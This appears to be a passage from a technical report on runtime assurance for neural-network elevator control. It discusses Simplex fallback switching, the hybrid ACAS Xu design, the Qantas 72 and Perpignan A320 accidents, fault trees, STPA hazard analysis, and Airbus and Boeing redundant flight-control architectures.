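The stored sequence passed its check before the system entered its present state, so the system always has a safe sequence to fall back on, provided it started with one. If the backup performs badly, the decision module rejects more of the advanced controller's commands, but the system remains just as safe. If a controller misses its deadline, the decision module uses a default command. Control returns to the advanced controller when its proposals pass the check again.

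In a case study with groups of simulated F-16s, the neural network controllers occasionally proposed unsafe commands, but the runtime checks prevented collisions.

For an elevator, this approach would require proof that the prediction is reliable, instead of proof that the reference is safe. A ten-second escape plan at 50 cycles per second contains 500 commands, and the monitor would have to predict their effect within one 20 ms cycle, using DAL A software. The plan is fixed in advance and does not react to gusts, so the prediction must allow for all of them. A manufacturer that already has a certified pitch control law gains little from this method. It is more attractive if the only available backup is hard to prove safe, such as a planner that solves an optimization problem in flight.

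### The switch itself

Suppose that the correct command is 1.0° and module 1's command jumps to 5.5°. The surface can't jump, so it starts moving towards 5.5° at 20° per second. The monitor waits for five successive exceedances, and at 50 samples per second, 80 ms pass between the first and the fifth. If those 80 ms are the whole time from fault to fallback, the surface travels:

20° per second × 0.08 seconds = 1.6°

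The elevator is then at 2.6°. Even if the reference commands exactly 1.0°, the surface needs another 80 ms to return. In a real system, computing, data transfer and actuator response would add to the delay.

The monitor could instead hold the last accepted value, 1.0°, from the first exceedance until the counter runs out, so the surface would not move. But if the correct command was changing at 20° per second, the held value would be 1.6° off by the end. Holding therefore helps most against sudden faults in steady flight and least in sharp manoeuvres.

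The reference and the learned command usually differ at the moment of the switch. In the first row of the earlier example, module 1 commands 3.1° and the reference 2.0°, so a direct switch changes the command by 1.1° in one cycle. Larger jumps can put noticeable loads on the structure and surprise the pilot. Engineers can soften them by fading out the initial difference over a time T:

command = r(t) + (c₀ − r₀)(1 − t/T)

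Here r(t) is the current reference output, r₀ is its value at the switch, and c₀ is the last command sent or, preferably, the measured position of the surface. This form freezes the initial difference between c₀ and r₀ and uses no new output from the rejected modules. It also lets the reference respond to disturbances immediately.

Fading prolongs any existing surface error. In the example with the 1.6° travel, a direct switch ends the error 160 ms after the fault. A half-second fade ends it after 580 ms, and the accumulated error is 3.6 times as large. A fade should therefore be no longer than the structural loads require. The monitor can use a much longer fade when it returns control to the learned modules, because that switch isn't urgent.

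A conventional control law also needs preparation because it usually has internal states. Most laws contain an integrator, which adds up the remaining error so that the law can remove it. While the learned modules are flying, the aircraft does not follow the reference's commands, so a small pitch error can persist. If the integrator adds 0.5° of elevator per second for every degree of pitch error, a constant error of 0.4° adds 12° of elevator in a minute. Switching to the reference would then drive the elevator to its limit.

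The usual remedy is to keep adjusting the integrator so that the reference's output matches the command actually sent. This makes the switch smooth, but it can carry a learned module's fault into the reference. If module 1 has just commanded 5.5° and the integrator has followed it, the reference will also command about 5.5° when it takes over. To avoid this, designers can let the integrator follow only slowly, use values from before the persistence time began, or limit the integrator to the range that steady flight requires. Each option makes the reference more independent but the jump at the switch somewhat larger.

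### Returning to the learned modules

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex design disabled the advanced controller after an unrecoverable command until someone manually re-enabled it. Engineers call this latching, and it prevents rapid switching between controllers, which is hazardous. If the difference between the learned outputs keeps crossing the threshold, an unlatched elevator command could alternate between 3.1° and 2.0° several times a second and produce the kind of oscillation the monitor should prevent.

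The Neural Simplex Architecture allows control to return. While the backup is in control, the neural network keeps computing commands that nothing carries out, an arrangement known as shadow mode. Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for giving control back to it:

- a simulation of the network flying the system shows no new switch within a set number of steps, such as the ten they used for the artificial pancreas;
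- or the system is far enough from the boundary at which a switch would occur.

Their formula for the second condition wrongly uses the largest distance to a switching state instead of the smallest, but their rover applies the idea correctly. The rover must stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, and at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second it needs another 0.2 metres to brake. At that speed, with an allowance of 0.01 metres for blind spots, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This gap of 0.4 metres guarantees that the backup won't have to take over again immediately.

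The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs and was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in those runs. Phan and colleagues used that time to retrain the network. They then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup on 1,000 new runs. The original network issued an unrecoverable command in 100 runs, and the retrained one did so in eight.

Learned elevator modules with fixed parameters cannot improve in flight. If the same conditions recur after control returns to them, the modules will disagree again. Developers could retrain the modules on the ground using recordings of fallbacks, but would then have to repeat the assurance work for the new versions.

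Phan and colleagues note that the choice of return condition does not affect safety, which is true if the decision module catches every unrecoverable command. This is less reassuring for the elevator arrangement, because its monitor cannot detect an error that both modules share inside the safety domain. A disagreement is evidence that at least one module is performing poorly, so control should not return to the modules merely because their outputs are close again.

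Before control returns automatically to the learned modules, they should therefore have passed both checks in shadow mode for some time, perhaps ten seconds. The aircraft should also be well inside the recoverable set, and the learned command should be close to the reference so that the change is small. After two or three fallbacks in one flight, the monitor should latch on the reference and allow no more automatic returns.

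If an elevator meets its target for nuisance trips, latching to the reference for the rest of the flight after the first fallback may be simpler than returning automatically. If the aircraft falls back once in 1,000 hours and flights last five hours, an average of 2.5 hours remain after a fallback, so latching would put the reference in control for only 0.25% of flying time. An automatic return is worth the effort of verifying it only if fallbacks are much more frequent or the reference is much worse to fly with.

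### The cost of switching too early or too late

Some fallbacks cannot be reversed. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a simulated six-rotor drone whose backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute. Acting too early ends a flight that would have gone well, while acting too late lets the drone leave its permitted airspace. The researchers set the wind so that a drone without the backup left this airspace in about a quarter of flights.

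They trained the switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the airspace and α for opening the parachute. At the last moment when the parachute can still keep the drone inside, these penalties favor opening it if the probability of leaving otherwise exceeds α. With α = 0.1, the monitor should open the parachute at a 20% risk but not at a 5% risk. Before that last moment, waiting carries no penalty and gives the monitor more information.

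Lazarus and colleagues compared the learned rule with one that opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the boundary. The fixed-distance rule treats a drone flying towards the boundary the same as one flying away from it. The learned rule also uses speed and wind, and it balanced safety and completed flights better across the settings tested. The results appear only as curves and cover one simple mission, so they do not show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

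The training showed that a switch can easily become too cautious. At first, the rule opened the parachute in every flight. Changing the amount of random experimentation did not help, so the researchers concluded that the cause was probably the rule's random starting weights for distance, speed and wind. They then estimated the starting weights from flights made with the fixed-distance rule.

They used a weighted sum of nine quantities for the switch because a neural network would be hard to verify. Even so, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues object in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that an AI-based monitor moves the certification problem to an additional component. For the elevator, designers could use learning to find a good switching boundary on the ground, then verify the resulting fixed rule like any other DAL A software.

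### Tables behind neural networks

In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, engineers know before the flight where the learned function needs its reference. ACAS Xu is the drone and air-taxi version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family. Once a second, it commands the aircraft to continue or to turn weakly or strongly left or right. It looks up its decisions in tables of about 4 gigabytes, too large for most avionics hardware.

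In 2021, Damour and colleagues replaced most of these tables with neural networks in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the possible encounters into boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. For every box, they used formal verification tools to check that:

decisions of the network ⊆ decisions of the table

The network may therefore give only advice that the table also gives somewhere in the same box. In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single answer, so the network must give that answer to pass. The original table entries for boxes that failed, or that the tools could not prove, went into a "safety net". In flight, a check module determines which box the aircraft is in and uses either the network or the table.

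For the two new network designs, the safety net's list of failed boxes took only about 4 kilobytes, compared with 974 kilobytes for an earlier published design. Pagetti (2023), in slides on the same line of research, reports that total memory fell from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. The networks were least accurate at short range, so the aircraft is more likely to need the table in close encounters, which are also the most dangerous.

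This fallback depends on the inputs, not on a comparison of outputs, so it needs no threshold, persistence time or second network, and the system uses the table from the first moment in a doubtful box. But the networks, the check module and the table all use the same measurements of the other aircraft. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the check module may choose the wrong box, and the table will give advice for the wrong encounter.

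The demonstration also covered only a small part of the full problem. Damour and colleagues considered only horizontal avoidance and fixed both aircraft's speeds, arguing that this usually represents the worst case. That left 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool took about 15 minutes, and slower exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not resolve. Without fixed speeds, there are about 37 billion boxes. At the same rate, the exact tools would need more than 600 years on the same hardware, although the work could be split across many computers.

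Agreement with the table matters because networks without such a safety net can fail in ways that isolated tests miss. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, note that most verification work checked properties of the networks alone, not whether the aircraft avoid each other. They found that an early compressed version did not always keep the aircraft safely apart. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, based a certification argument for the ACAS Xu example on the draft joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, but stress that the argument reflects their own interpretation of the draft.

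The method could transfer to elevator control if engineers had a complete reference table or control law to compare the learned module with. They could then verify the module region by region and use the reference wherever the two differed. But the module could never improve on the reference, because any departure from it, even a better command, would count as a failure. The approach therefore suits networks meant to save memory or computing time rather than to fly the aircraft better.

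### Why fly the learned modules at all?

If the reference can safely fly the aircraft, adding two learned modules that sometimes fail seems hard to justify on safety grounds alone for an ordinary elevator. The manufacturer has to develop the reference to DAL A anyway. Flying with it all the time would remove the risk that both modules have learned the same error, as well as the cost of building the modules and the monitor.

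The learned modules are used for their performance. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The reference only has to be safe, so it can be uncomfortable, inefficient or unable to complete the mission. A parachute, for example, protects people on the ground even though the parcel isn't delivered. Phan and colleagues add that a backup can be simpler if it doesn't have to perform well for long.

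Memory can be another reason, as in hybrid ACAS Xu. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, notes that even the complete tables divide continuous measurements into discrete steps and cover only one other aircraft at a time, whereas a drone may meet several.

The objection therefore holds when a certified reference fits on the aircraft and performs almost as well as the learned modules, or when the safety domain is so narrow that the monitor rejects the commands that would improve performance. Schweiger and colleagues class more efficient neural flight controllers as "nice to have". A manufacturer would need to show a measurable gain, such as lower fuel use or lighter structural loads, to justify the extra risk and cost. The objection fails when the reference is safe but too large, too slow or too limited for everyday use.

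### When no certified alternative exists

Schweiger and colleagues say that runtime assurance fits existing certification rules if engineers can build the monitor and the backup by currently accepted methods and strictly separate them from the AI. Engineers cannot do this for some functions, and the leading example is sense-and-avoid, in which an uncrewed aircraft must detect other aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Schweiger and colleagues judge that no classical technology is sufficient for this and rate the need for a solution as urgent.

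If no equivalent function exists, the aircraft may still be able to fall back on a safe action that does not need the function. Schweiger and colleagues describe a taxiing system that used a learned component to follow the centreline. When that component could not keep up, the runtime assurance system slowed or stopped the aircraft. This works for what they call fail-passive applications, where the function can safely stop, but not for fail-active ones, where it must continue after a failure.

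A human pilot can be the fallback if there is enough time. A pilot who needs several seconds to understand the situation can take over route planning but cannot correct an elevator fault within 80 ms. A parachute can be deployed sooner, but it needs enough height to open and a clear area below.

The second objection therefore holds when a function must continue, no conventional source can perform it and there is no safe way to stop in time. Elevator control on a conventional aircraft does not meet these conditions, since engineers have certified pitch control laws for decades, but it can come close after severe damage. The modified F-15 of Larson and colleagues used a learned controller partly to cope with a jammed tail surface, a kind of failure that can also shrink the recoverable set of the conventional laws. If only the learned controller can still fly the aircraft, switching away from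 it could cause an accident.

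## How the arrangement fails and how each failure shows

Most failures of the arrangement involve ordinary parts in ordinary conditions, and only rarely does it fail because of severe damage that only a learned controller could handle. Some failures trigger a fallback message at once. Others pass both of the monitor's checks, so the crew has no reason to suspect a problem until the aircraft responds wrongly.

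| Failure | Typical cause | What the monitor detects | What the crew or flight data would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed error inside the domain | Both modules learned the same mistake | Nothing | No message; pitching that nobody commanded; two learned outputs that both lie far from the reference | Narrower domain; more dissimilar training data |
| Shared sensor fault | Ice, water or a faulty air data unit | Nothing, if both modules read the same bad value | A reading that stays flat or conflicts with other instruments | Separate sensors; checks for frozen or impossible readings |
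| Drift below the threshold | A sensor that slowly loses its calibration | A difference too small to fail the test | An average difference that grows over many flights | Trend checks on the ground |
| Repeated switching | A difference that hovers near the threshold, with automatic return | Checks that fail and pass in turn | Several fallback messages; a command that jumps between two values | Latching, or a stricter condition for return |
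| Nuisance trip | Gusts, or outputs computed at different moments | A real exceedance | A fallback message without an upset; safe learned outputs on replay | Less noise, better time alignment or a wider threshold |
| Late switching | A long persistence time, or a fault that comes and goes | A failed check that has not lasted long enough | Abnormal motion before the message appears | Shorter persistence time; a counter that does not reset |
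| Reference invalid in the present state | An aircraft that is damaged, iced or already beyond recovery | A failed check, then nothing more | A fallback message, then motion that keeps getting worse | Earlier switching, based on the aircraft's state |
| Monitor or switch defect | A design mistake, a wrong unit or broken hardware | Possibly nothing, since the monitor may be at fault | A command that doesn't follow from the recorded outputs and the decision rule | A second monitor channel; a switch that defaults to the reference |
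| Undetected loss of the reference | Hardware that breaks while idle | Nothing, unless it also checks the reference | Nothing until a fallback, then a missing or frozen command | Running and checking the reference on every cycle |

A nuisance trip and a justified fallback may look identical in the cockpit. To tell them apart afterwards, engineers need recordings of both learned outputs, the reference output, the result of each check, the command sent and the control surface's position. The reference output is worth recording on every flight because, if both modules make the same mistake, the only evidence may be that both outputs are far from the reference. A large distance can also mean that the learned command was better.

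Drift is easier to find on the ground than in the air. Two healthy modules in the earlier example differ by about 0.42° from moment to moment, which hides an offset of 0.1°. The average of 360 independent samples varies by only about 0.02°, so the same offset would stand out there. A slow rise in the number of fallbacks over several months would be another sign of drift.

Two Airbus accidents in late 2008 show how some of these failures look in practice. Neither involved machine learning, but both began with false angle-of-attack readings, and each tested a mechanism that the elevator arrangement also depends on.

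### Two sensors that froze together

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France as flight 888T. The crew was checking its systems before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed in position for the rest of the flight. The crew later lost control while testing the protections that should prevent a stall, and all seven people on board died.

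AINonline's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) traces the blockage to maintenance technicians who rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors. Water got in and froze at altitude. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* gives the blocked positions as 4.2° and 3.8°, both plausible in cruise. A domain check would have accepted either value, and a consistency test would have measured a difference of only 0.4°.

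The A320 had a third sensor, but two wrong sensors that agree can outvote a correct one. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the second accident, describes a December 1991 test flight of an A340 that used the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm. Two sensors on one side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the unit supplying the correct value. On flight 888T, the same logic would have rejected the only sensor that could still move.

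The consistency test assumes that two sources that agree are probably right. In the accident, two sensors agreed because the same maintenance job had blocked both. Two learned elevator modules that read these sensors could likewise agree on a wrong command, even if they were trained very differently.

It also shows what can happen when people rely on a protection that has stopped working without their knowledge. Flight Safety Foundation reports the BEA's finding that the crew did not know the sensors were blocked and flew the low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the protection did not act at the expected speed, but the crew kept slowing down until the aircraft stalled.

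A check for frozen readings could have exposed the fault. In level flight, the wing needs a higher angle of attack as the aircraft slows, so readings that stay at 4.2° and 3.8° throughout a large loss of speed cannot be right. An elevator monitor could run this check before using a sensor reading to select the safety domain.

### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

About seven weeks earlier, on 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. One of the Airbus A330's three air data inertial reference units, which supply values such as airspeed, attitude and angle of attack, began sending brief false values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw people against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

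The computers had a filter against false readings. They normally used the average of angle-of-attack values 1 and 2. If either value strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They rejected the unit supplying that value only if the value stayed too far from the median for more than one second.

The ATSB describes a simulation that reproduced the recorded elevator movement:

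1. A spike in value 1 triggered the filter, and the computers held an angle of attack of 2.3°.
2. The spike ended within one second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, a second spike of 50.6° was present.
4. The computers took a fresh sample without comparing the three values and without limiting the change. They averaged 50.6° with the correct 2.3° and obtained about 26°.

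At 26°, the aircraft would have been close to or in a stall. One protective function therefore added 4° of nose-down elevator and another added 6°. The captain pulled back at once, but his sidestick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

In this accident, it was not unreasonable to have a persistence time or to hold an old value while a fault was being confirmed. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could fly on an old value in a sharp manoeuvre, so the computers had to take a new one at that point. The mistake was to accept the new value without checking it. In the elevator arrangement, the monitor should therefore replace a held command with a new learned command only if the new command passes both checks.

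Qantas 72 also involved a switch to a backup that shared the fault. A certified elevator reference might share a fault too if it read the same sensors as the learned modules. Each flight-control computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, with software written by different teams from the same specification. Both channels applied the same rule to the same spikes, so both computed a nose-down command. They sampled the data at slightly different times, and this small difference eventually registered as a fault in computer 1.

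Control then passed, as designed, to other computers with the same algorithm, but none of the switches removed the false data. In less than three minutes, the role of master moved from computer 1 to computer 3, then to 2, back to 3 and back to 1. The second pitch-down began while computer 2 was master.

The crew received many warnings but little useful information. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was not close to stalling or overspeeding. A message reported a fault in the unit's inertial part, but not in the part that supplied the angle of attack. The best clue was probably that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated while the first officer's stayed steady.

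The records were also coarse. The flight recorder stored some computer states only every four seconds, and a separate maintenance report gave the elevator faults only to the nearest minute. A recorder that samples every four seconds could miss most of a brief disagreement between two learned modules, because many computing cycles pass between samples.

The two accidents are also connected. The filter that failed on Qantas 72 was part of the remedy for a problem found on a 1991 test flight, when the A320's algorithm rejected a correct value. The redesigned version would still reject a correct value if the other two were wrong by similar amounts. Airbus knew this and calculated the probability as below one in a billion per flight hour, using failure analyses from the manufacturers of the air data units. Such analyses cover how a unit breaks, so they are unlikely to include maintenance errors,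 such as a technician letting water into two sensors in one session.

Airbus's final safety assessment of the flight controls ran to more than 2,000 pages and classed an uncontrollable pitch-down as hazardous, but Airbus had not identified that spikes 1.2 seconds apart could cause one. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

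### A fault tree with assumed rates

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply probabilities where several independent failures must occur together, and add them where any one is enough. For the elevator, the unwanted event is a dangerous command or no valid command.

The rates below are invented:

- Each learned module makes a dangerous error 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours.
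- A common cause accounts for 5% of these errors and produces nearly the same wrong command in both modules.
- The domain check catches 90% of agreed errors.
- The switch or the reference fails in one fallback out of 100,000.

The rate of agreed errors that pass both checks is then:

10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The other 95% of errors affect one module at a time. If the consistency test catches all of them, they cause this many fallbacks:

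2 × 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

Multiplying by the chance that the switch or the reference fails gives:

1.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Two unrelated errors could also overlap by chance. If each lasts ten seconds, this happens about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, and most of those pairs would fail one of the checks, so they can be left out of the fault tree.

Agreed errors make up 99.6% of the total. The ATSB notes that A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours when it examined the Qantas accident. Over 28 million hours, the assumed rates imply about 14 undetected agreed errors and a 5% chance of a failed fallback.

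| Improvement | Undetected agreed errors per hour | Failed fallbacks per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Switch and reference fail a tenth as often | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Each module errs half as often | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Common causes fall from 5% to 1% of errors | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
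| Domain check catches 99% of agreed errors | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All four | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Improving the domain check cuts the total by about 90%, while improving the reference hardly changes it. Claimed improvements to the domain check are also more credible, because engineers can verify its limits directly. The common-cause share is roughly equal to the error correlation ρ, and even the assumed 5% is close to the lowest value that a million test situations could support.

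With all four improvements, the total is still about five times the limit for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the safety domain excludes every catastrophic command, as the DAL C allocation requires, the remaining agreed errors only have to meet the limit for a hazardous failure, 10⁻⁷ per hour. The original rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour exceeds that limit too, but a domain check that catches 99% of agreed errors would bring the rate below it.

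Failed fallbacks still need attention because they alone, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, reach almost twice the catastrophic limit. The assumed failure probability of one in 100,000 is also optimistic, since the reference in the earlier example, tested only before each five-hour flight, was unavailable 2.5 times as often. Testing the reference every minute would reduce the probability that it is unavailable to about eight in 100 million, if the test finds every fault.

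Nuisance trips make this worse. At the permitted rate of one in 1,000 hours, they would outnumber the fallbacks in the tree by about five to one. If the switch failed to act on a nuisance trip, it would do no harm, because the learned output was safe. But if the reference were missing, the trip would leave a healthy system without a valid command. If the one-in-100,000 chance of failure came entirely from the reference, nuisance trips would add 10⁻⁸ such events per hour.

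The tree also leaves out shared sensors. In its Qantas investigation, the ATSB knew of three episodes of the spike fault in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, an observed rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the modules, the monitor and the reference all depended on one such unit, and every episode produced a dangerous command, this fault would contribute about 12 times as much as the failed fallbacks.

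### A hazard analysis of a neural controller

A fault tree contains only the failures engineers have thought of. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine the commands and feedback that pass between parts of a system, which can reveal hazards even when every part works as designed.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers one aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. If the network's commands would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the test range, a runtime-assurance function changes them as little as possible. A separate envelope monitor can hand control to a human safety pilot, who can also take over at any time.

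The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers listed five unacceptable losses, such as death or a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them, such as loss of control.
2. They drew a diagram of which part commands which, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each signal, they asked whether it could cause harm if a part sent it in the wrong situation, did not send it, sent it too early or too late, or kept sending it for too long or too short a time. They call such cases unsafe control actions.
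4. They described how each unsafe action could arise and wrote requirements to prevent it.

Several results apply almost directly to the elevator arrangement:

| Unsafe control action | How it could arise | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network sends no command | A fault in the network | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| The network's command is early or late | It falls out of step with the other parts | Use a common time reference |
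| The assurance function sends an unsafe command | A faulty position report | Check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits |
| The assurance function sends its command late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| The assurance function sends no command | Lost data, or no safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| The selector sends a harmful command | A switching fault, or feet per second where the receiver expects knots | Default to the safety pilot; match units and formats |
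| The envelope monitor switches without need | Noise near a limit | Keep the controller within the limits even with noise |
| The envelope monitor does not switch when needed | A fault in the monitor | Default to pilot control and report the fault |

Hobbs and colleagues also require designers to set acceptable rates for missed detections and false alarms. If a crew switches the assurance function off in flight, the interface must check, before turning it back on, whether the aircraft is already too close to another aircraft or outside its permitted area, because the function may then have no safe command left. An elevator monitor that restarts in flight would need a similar check that the aircraft is still in a recoverable state.

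Some requirements would need to change for an airliner's elevator. A faulty switch should default to the certified reference, because a pilot is too slow to correct an elevator fault. A faulty learned module should send an explicit fault signal rather than a default value, which might look ordinary enough to pass the domain check.

The requirement for a common time reference conflicts with Airbus practice. The A330's computers and channels deliberately ran on unsynchronized clocks so that they sampled the sensors at slightly different times, which made the monitoring more robust, according to the ATSB. A common clock would reduce harmless differences between two learned modules' outputs, but it would also make both modules more likely to read the same brief sensor spike. Separate clocks with timestamped outputs would keep some of the protection against such spikes.

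The analysis assigns no probabilities, so it cannot show which hazard matters most. Hobbs and colleagues describe the detailed requirements as work in progress. Many of the requirements call for a "contingency plan", and the researchers acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task in itself.

Have Leash also has only one learned controller, so its hazards do not include errors shared by two modules. Asking the same questions about the elevator arrangement would uncover them, since one unsafe control action there is the monitor sending a learned command when both modules are wrong in the same way. The question about duration would lead engineers to consider a held value expiring too soon, which is close to what went wrong on Qantas 72. But they would still have to think of a second spike occurring just as the value expires. Airbus had considered angle-of-attack spikes when it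 redesigned the algorithm and concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single unit.

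## Comparison with other redundant flight-control designs

Qantas Flight 72 exposed a weakness in the command-and-monitor pair, which Airbus has used on its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320. The design has a good record overall, and of the conventional designs it is the most similar to the learned arrangement. The Boeing 777 instead uses three computers, so that a faulty one can be outvoted by the others.

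### Airbus: pairs that disconnect themselves

An Airbus flight-control computer contains two channels, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe how the command channel positions a control surface while the monitoring channel checks that it does so correctly. If their results diverge significantly, the channel that detects the problem uses relays to cut the computer's outputs. The monitoring channel can also switch off a solenoid valve, which puts the actuator in standby, so a faulty command channel cannot keep moving the surface.

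When the two channels disagree, another complete pair takes over, so it doesn't matter that the comparison doesn't show which channel is wrong. On the A340-600, the primary computer PRIM1 normally controls pitch. If it fails, PRIM2 takes over through actuators on other hydraulic circuits, and two secondary computers (SECs) back up PRIM2. Any one of the four can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety objectives, and the fourth lets an airline depart with one computer out of order.

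The standby computers stay powered so that hidden faults show up before the computers are needed. The rules forbid designs in which one failure combined with a hidden one could cause a catastrophe, unless maintenance requirements are very strict. A certified elevator reference needs to stay powered for the same reason.

The two types of computer differ on purpose. On the A380, they use different processors, specifications and code-generation tools. The secondary computers have fewer functions and less demanding comfort requirements, which makes them simpler and more robust. During one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the aircraft lost both of its main elevator and aileron computers to overheating. Traverse and colleagues cite this as one of two cases in which the dissimilar computers kept the system available.

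Airbus found that it could no longer rely on chance to make two teams' designs differ. With fewer electronics suppliers, teams that choose their components separately will probably pick some of the same ones, so Airbus now has them agree to use different components. Similarly, two teams building learned modules could choose the same simulator or software library, so someone has to decide in advance what must differ.

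In the learned arrangement, modules 1 and 2 resemble the two channels of a primary computer, and the certified reference resembles the simpler secondary computer that backs it up. But Airbus develops its flight controls to DAL A and adds dissimilarity as further protection, whereas the learned arrangement relies on its architecture to justify DAL C for the modules.

An Airbus secondary computer is also a command-and-monitor pair, so it can still detect its own errors after it takes over. In the basic elevator arrangement, nothing checks the reference's output after a fallback. Designers could make the reference such a pair too, but they would then need to decide what controls the elevator if its two outputs disagree.

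Airbus pairs also need valid data. If only one air data unit remains, the computers partly check it against independent sources such as an accelerometer, and warnings replace the protections that keep the aircraft within its safe limits. If no unit remains, a direct law takes over, with settings that depend only on flap and slat positions. These steps help when the system detects that a sensor has failed, but they did not help on Qantas 72, where both channels processed the same false readings in the same way.

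An older patent application, Sperry Corporation's *Digital fail operational automatic flight control system utilising redundant dissimilar data processing* (1986), describes a system that also relies on self-checking computers. It has two independent subsystems, each with a dual-channel computer, and is meant to keep working after a first "generic" failure, a design error present in every copy of a component.

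### Boeing 777: three lanes in each of three computers

The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes, and all nine lanes calculate the same control laws. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, calls the lanes identical, while FlightGlobal reports that each computer has three different sets of microprocessors, data interfaces and power supplies. The two descriptions are compatible if Bartley means only that the lanes perform the same function.

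Within each computer, one of the three lanes is the master and transmits the results. If any lane produces a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its command for each actuator with those from the other two computers and sends on the middle value. Four actuator control units, which are mainly analogue, turn the result into movement.

After the first fault, the system still works normally, but with less redundancy. A computer can run on two lanes, though a later disagreement between them would be as hard to resolve as one between two learned modules. According to Bartley, airlines may fly for ten days with two failed lanes in different computers, but for only one day with a whole computer out of action.

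The different processors protect against generic errors. A design fault in one type of processor could disable one lane in every computer, leaving six working lanes. If all nine lanes used that processor, the same fault could disable them all. Yeh's patent, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, describes a design with only two lanes per computer, built with dissimilar processors and compilers (the programs that translate source code for a processor). Yeh calls this design fail-passive to generic errors, meaning that such an error causes a missing command rather than a wrong one. But if the same error affects every computer at once, they may all stop sending commands.

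Different processors can't correct a mistaken requirement, and Littlewood and colleagues reported that Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777. The aircraft therefore also has simpler operating modes. If it loses all air data, the computers switch to a secondary mode without envelope protection. In direct mode, the actuator control units bypass the flight computers and follow the pilot's controls.

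The learned modules correspond more closely to lanes than to whole computers. To survive hardware failures, an aircraft would need to run the elevator arrangement on several computers. Three computers with two modules each would run three copies of the same two networks, so a learned mistake in module 1 would appear on all three computers at once.

### Taking the middle of three commands

Middle-value selection sorts three outputs and sends the middle one. For elevator commands of 3.1°, 5.6° and 2.0°, it sends 3.1°. It needs no threshold. If two of the three values are good, the middle value is one of them or lies between them, however wrong the third is.

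Here the third value is the reference output. The table applies the rule to the four earlier cases.

| u1, u2 and reference | Middle value | Elevator arrangement sends |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1°, 3.6°, 2.0° | 3.1° | 3.1°, 3.6° or 3.35° |
| 3.1°, 5.6°, 2.0° | 3.1° | 2.0° |
| 7.0°, 6.4°, 2.0° | 6.4° | 2.0° |
| 5.5°, 5.7°, 2.0° (right value 1.0°) | 5.5° | 5.5°, 5.7° or 5.6° |

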